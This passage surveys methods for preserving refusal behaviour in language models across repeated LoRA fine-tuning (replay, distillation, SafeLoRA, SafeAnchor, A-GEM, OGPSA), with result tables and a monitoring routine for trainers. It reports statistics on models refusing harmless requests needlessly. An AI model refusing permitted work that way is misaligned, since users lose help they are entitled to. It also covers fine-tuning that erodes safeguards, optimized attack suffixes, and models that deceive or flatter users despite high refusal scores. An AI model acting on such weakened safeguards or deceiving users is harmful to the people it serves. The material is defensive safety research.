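Even a single customization can affect safety very differently depending on the task. Alssum and colleagues safety-trained LLaMA2-7B themselves and then fine-tuned it. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, 46.4% after Python programming and 6.2% after classifying movie reviews. Guo and colleagues, however, found that the order in which they trained a model on three domains hardly mattered. Ordinary LoRA finished with a safety score between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. Their score also includes truthfulness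 and bias, which may hide differences in refusals.

### Teaching refusals or copying the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado next mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5000. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that resembled a harmful one with a helpful answer. They tested two ways of using the examples, with the loss

L = L_task + β L_answers + α L_copy.

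L_answers is the usual next-token loss on the supplied answers, so it trains the model to give them. L_copy is the mean squared difference between the logits (the scores for each possible next token) of the model being trained and those of the original model. It trains the model to behave as the original did on these examples, which is a form of distillation.

To measure needless refusals, they used 500 harmless requests that look harmful, taken from OR-Bench-Hard. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders.

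| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation kept each model's safety behaviour close to its original state. That works for Llama-3-8B if its owner accepts its many needless refusals, but it leaves Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. Training on the supplied answers made Mistral much safer but much less useful on difficult harmless requests. Llama's loss of usefulness was clearer on XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, where this training raised needless refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%. With distillation, the rate was 4.5%.

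The mix of examples gives some control over how often the model refuses. In two orders with Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced needless refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether a geometric measure could replace these behavioural tests. They calculated each model's refusal direction, a single vector at one layer, by subtracting the model's average internal activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Its cosine similarity to the original Mistral's direction was 0.976 after distillation, 0.718 after training on supplied answers and 0.737 after training on the tasks alone. The last two models' directions differed from the original's by almost the same amount, but one model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests and the other to 70%.

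They did not measure overlap between the adapters' subspaces, so their experiments do not show whether this overlap predicts the loss of safety. The failure of the refusal direction is a reason to be cautious about using any geometric measure alone.

They also tried SafeLoRA, an earlier method that builds its record of safety from two sets of weights. For each matrix, let V be the difference between the chat model and the same model before instruction tuning. SafeLoRA computes

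P = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and replaces an update BA with PBA if the cosine between the two is at most a threshold τ. It thus keeps output directions that earlier training changed, whereas O-LoRA avoids directions that earlier adapters used. P is also not a true projection, because its strength depends on the size of V. If V has a single nonzero entry of 3, P multiplies that direction by 9/3 = 3 instead of leaving it alone.

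At τ = 0.5, SafeLoRA reduced Llama's harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised needless refusals from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's harmful answers rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. At τ = 1, where the rule changes every update, one Mistral run gave harmful answers to 50.4% of requests, close to the original model's 52.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task scores for these runs, so SafeLoRA may have removed much of what the model had learned.

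### SafeAnchor: finding a safety subspace and keeping new training out of it

SafeAnchor estimates the missing record of safety training from a small set of examples. Guo and colleagues designed it for a sequence of customizations, and it works as follows:

1. Collect 500 examples of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to each layer's adapter, with A and B flattened into one vector g.
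3. Average the matrices ggᵀ over the examples. The result F is an estimate of the Fisher information, which is large in directions where a small change strongly affects the probability of the safe answers. Take the leading eigenvectors of F, enough to cover 90% of its total, as the columns of V.
4. While training on a new domain, replace each task gradient g with g − (1 − α)VVᵀg. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller in layers where F is larger.
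5. Add a small loss that penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety examples.
6. After each domain, test the model on 200 other harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current domain's data.
7. Recompute F with the new model and merge its leading directions into V.

For example, if V contains only the first coordinate and α = 0.2, a task gradient of (2, 5) becomes (0.4, 5). About eight directions per layer covered 90% of F, while the adapter for a query matrix has 131,072 parameters, so the method restricts learning very little.

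The table gives the average safety score on Llama-2-7B-Chat over five random seeds. SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety. All methods start at 91.4.

| After | Ordinary LoRA | 10% safety data | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 85.2 |
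| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor still lost about 2 safety points per domain, and the loss did not level off. After the first three domains, its average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA and 38.2 for the original model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA.

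In the ablation, projection accounts for most of the safety gain. Strict projection (α = 0) raised the final safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. The variable α raised the scores to 82.4 and 60.8. The extra loss in step 5 added 1.3 points of safety, and the monitoring in step 6 added 1.5. Oddly, weaker projection improved safety even though it lets back in some of the change the method is meant to block. Perhaps some of that change was helpful.

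The safety score needs careful interpretation. It averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, a truthfulness score from TruthfulQA and a score for lack of bias. The original model's average of 91.4 would require at least 74.2 on TruthfulQA, even with perfect scores on the other two. Bach and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores of only 38 to 50 for newer models after fine-tuning, although the test can be scored in several ways. Ordinary LoRA's average of 24.9 after five harmless domains would mean that it destroyed most of the model's truthfulness and fairness as well as its refusals, which is hard to believe. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but separate scores would be much more informative.

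Guo and colleagues list the same average task score, 61.4, after each training stage (medicine, law and code), although the model should improve as it learns each domain. The repeated figure is probably the final score, so it does not show how well the model learned each domain.

Anyone implementing SafeAnchor should also check how each adapter is initialized, because this affects what the stored directions mean. The gradient with respect to B depends on A, so if each domain starts with a new random A, the same entry of B represents a different change to the model. Guo and colleagues found that the safety directions after successive domains had average cosines of 0.87 to 0.91, which suggests that their adapters shared starting values. The gradient with respect to A is also zero while B is zero, so if the trainer computes V with a fresh adapter, the projection cannot constrain A during the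 first domain. Guo and colleagues trained with AdamW, which can weaken the projection, as it can with adaptive SVD.

Overlap with the safety subspace may matter, because code training moved the subspace most and triggered two of the three repairs. But three repairs are too few to establish a pattern, and code always came last in those runs.

### Projection compared with replay

Alssum and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, though with only one customization after safety training. They first trained base models on 5000 harmful requests with refusals and 5000 harmless requests with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned these models with rank-8 LoRA adapters and tested six continual learning methods.

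Their projection method, A-GEM, keeps a store of safety examples and computes their average gradient g_safe during training. If the task gradient g has a negative dot product with g_safe, a step for the task would raise the safety loss. A-GEM then replaces g with

g − [(g · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

Suppose the safety gradient g_safe is (0, 1). A-GEM changes a task gradient of (3, −1) to (3, 0) but leaves (3, 1) unchanged, because the same step would reduce both losses. It is less strict than O-LoRA or InfLoRA, which discourage or block updates along a protected direction whatever their sign. Alssum and colleagues write that A-GEM's projection ensures the safety loss does not rise, but their argument holds only for small steps.

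Of the other five methods, DER uses distillation on stored safety examples, as in the replay experiments above. Refresh trains on stored examples and adds a step to weaken some of what the model has just learned. EWC penalizes changes to individual weights that matter for safety. LwF needs no stored examples and keeps the model's last hidden states on the customer's data close to those of the safety-trained model. MagMax merges the models after training and keeps the larger of the two changes to each weight.

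The table gives results for LLaMA2-7B after harmless customization. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with, averaged over three test sets.

| Method | Maths: harmful | Reviews: harmful | Code: harmful | Maths: score | Reviews: score | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
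| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Refresh | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |

On harmless data, projection was almost as safe as DER and scored slightly higher on all three tasks. It was less safe than DER when 10% of the customer's examples were harmful, with compliance rates of 6.8% to 16.6%, compared with 1.7% to 5.9% for DER. A projection can only remove the part of an update that reduces safety, while replay also pushes the model back towards safe answers.

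LwF is attractive for a trainer with no safety data, but some of the figures reported for it are doubtful. Alssum and colleagues give the same three compliance rates for harmless data and for data with 10% harmful examples, so they probably copied one set from the other. A separate table gives 2.8% for harmless maths training, which supports at least the harmless-data result.

The study measured needless refusals only after training on partly harmful data. The rate averaged 8.9% to 16.1% with DER, compared with about 1% with no protection. The study did not measure needless refusals for A-GEM, so A-GEM's advantage in task scores may not carry over to ordinary use.

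Selecting training data to avoid conflict is much less effective on its own. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In one setting, models complied with 83% of harmful requests after training on random examples and 54% after training on those with the least conflicting gradients. A-GEM may do better because it checks for conflict throughout training, while a fixed selection relies on gradients that go out of date as the weights change.

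Replay looks weaker in the SafeAnchor experiments, where mixing in 10% safety data left a score of only 64.8 after three domains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used almost the same proportion, one example in eleven, and reduced Mistral's harmful answers to 1%. The choice of data may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues took their examples from BeaverTails, which also contains harmful answers. Alssum and colleagues used some of those answers as harmful training data. Replay and projection both depend on good safety examples. When a trainer has them, DER is the simpler method to try first.

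### OGPSA: protecting general ability while training for safety

Safety training can itself damage a model's other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, reverse the roles of the two tasks. General ability is now the earlier task, and safety is the new one. Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small sets of general examples, makes them orthonormal and stores them as the columns of U. Each safety gradient g then becomes

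g − UUᵀg.

This is the projection used in Orthogonal Gradient Descent, but with only two stored directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. For a 7-billion-parameter model, two full gradients take up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which is manageable, whereas hundreds per task would be too much to store. Sun and colleagues estimate each direction from up to 200 examples.

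Training used 10,000 safety examples. The table gives results for ordinary supervised training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrongReject tests resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA tests accuracy on short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
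|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 |
| With Gradient Projection Memory | 86.7 | 1.1 | 61.9 |
| With OGPSA | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the model's original ability to follow instructions. Replaying general examples weakened the safety gain and still did worse than OGPSA on IFEval. It also took 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes for safety training alone.

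The paper's summary score exaggerates the overall improvement. Sun and colleagues average the relative changes on ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. For supervised training of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, OGPSA raised this average gain from 20.2% to 31.5%. SimpleQA accounts for the entire increase because its score rose from 0.72 to 2.88, a large change relative to the original score of 1.90. The improvement on IFEval was more modest for that model, with safety training lowering the score from 67.3 to 57.1 and OGPSA raising it to 60.3.

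Another of their experiments compared recording gradients once and reusing them with updating them during training. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on preferences between answers, recomputing U every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35. A fixed U gave 1.50, slightly below the 1.57 without OGPSA. The gradient directions had gone out of date within a single training run. A trainer who wants to protect safety through several customizations should therefore keep the safety examples so that the directions can be recomputed as the model changes.

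### Restricting the update or choosing the examples

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, split each update BA into a part that they consider critical for safety and a remainder that learns the task:

BA = P·BA + (I − P)BA.

P projects onto directions with high Fisher information. The training loss penalizes the first part heavily, limits the second and discourages overlap between them. On one Llama 3 model, the method reduced the decline in safety behaviour by up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning.

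Das and colleagues identify safety-relevant directions using Fisher information computed from the task loss, which finds directions that matter for the task. They report that changes along these directions also harmed refusals, but this does not show that safety is most vulnerable there. SafeAnchor identifies safety-relevant directions more directly, by using safety examples. P also acts on the output side, so the adapter can still respond to a harmful request by changing the output in other directions.

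Bach and colleagues choose which examples to train on instead of changing the adapter. In each batch, they discard examples with unusually high or low loss, compute the size of each remaining example's gradient and train on the 20% of the batch with gradient sizes closest to the median. They expect examples with very large gradients to pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

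| Model | All examples | Random 20% | Selected 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

The figures are percentages of harmful requests that the models complied with, averaged over the four training stages. The random-selection control shows that training on less data explains part of the improvement but not most of it. Compared with training on all the data, average task scores were about the same on Llama-3.1-8B and higher on the Qwen models. The method needs no safety examples but adds 51% to the computation.

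Bach and colleagues suggest that large gradients often come from tasks with short answers, because chat models tend to write long ones. The results of Alssum and colleagues do not fit this well, because movie-review classification had the shortest answers of their three tasks and did by far the least damage.

### What refusal tests leave out

Apart from the comparison with partly harmful data above, all these results concern customization on harmless data. Someone who sets out to remove a model's safeguards can choose examples for that purpose and switch off any protection. Most of the tests also use fixed requests in a single turn. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that their results do not cover multi-turn attacks, prompt injection or attacks tailored to the model. Guo and colleagues tested automatically optimized suffixes, but used only 20 optimization steps instead of the usual 500. SafeAnchor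 refused 78.4% of those requests, compared with 34.8% for O-LoRA and 31.2% for ordinary LoRA.

Refusal is also a narrow part of alignment. A model could refuse every request for a weapon and still deceive its users, flatter them or confidently give them wrong medical advice. Das and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation and deception can persist in a model with high refusal scores. Their test set, DriftCheck, has 5000 unsafe prompts and 5000 safe ones, but many of the safe ones are plain factual questions, such as who discovered penicillin. Only an extremely cautious model would refuse those, so they are a poor test of needless refusals.

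### A checking routine for repeated customization

Before the first customization, the trainer should save the original weights and the original model's answers to four fixed sets of prompts:

- at least 200 harmful requests, covering the kinds of harm that matter for the planned use;
- at least 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones;
- 100 or more open-ended instructions, along with some whose requirements a program can check;
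- a sample of general questions and ordinary requests from users.

The trainer should also set aside a few hundred safety examples for training that don't overlap with the test prompts, and store the original model's logits on them for DER. Alssum and colleagues found that 50 examples worked nearly as well as 250 for one task, even with some harmful training data, so a shortage of safety examples is rarely a reason to skip this step.

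After each customization, the trainer runs all four sets with the same prompt format, sampling settings and judge, and also tests the model on every earlier task. A person should read some of the answers, particularly those that changed, because automated judges make mistakes. For open-ended instructions, the reviewer should compare the new answer with the original without knowing which is which.

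Each customized model's safety score should always be compared with the original model's. With SafeAnchor, safety fell by 1.6, 2.7 and 1.9 points over the first three domains. If the trainer compared each model only with the one before it, an alarm set for a 5% drop would never go off, but together the drops amount to 6.8% of the original score.

Using the same prompts each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the original model gave harmful answers to 12 of 240 requests and the customized model gives them to 26. If 18 answers changed from safe to harmful and 4 from harmful to safe, random variation would produce a split this uneven about 0.4% of the time. A split of 7 to 5 would not be concerning by itself, though even a single answer may be concerning if it is dangerous.

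If harmful answers have clearly increased, the trainer should stop further customization and try a short repair on safety examples mixed with the current task's data. Across the three repairs in the SafeAnchor experiments, 200 steps raised the average monitoring score from 86.2 to 88.9. Doubling the steps added only 0.2 points and reduced task performance further. After a repair, the trainer has to repeat every test, especially the one for needless refusals. A second set of harmful requests, which the trainer never uses to decide on repairs, helps show whether the improvement is general.

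If one or two repairs don't bring the model back within the limits, the trainer should restore the last version that passed and customize it again, with DER from the start or with less training. The same applies if instruction following has collapsed or needless refusals make the model impractical. Saving a full copy after every customization makes this easy. Subtracting an old adapter from the merged weights is less reliable because later adapters were trained on top of it, so the result is an untested combination.
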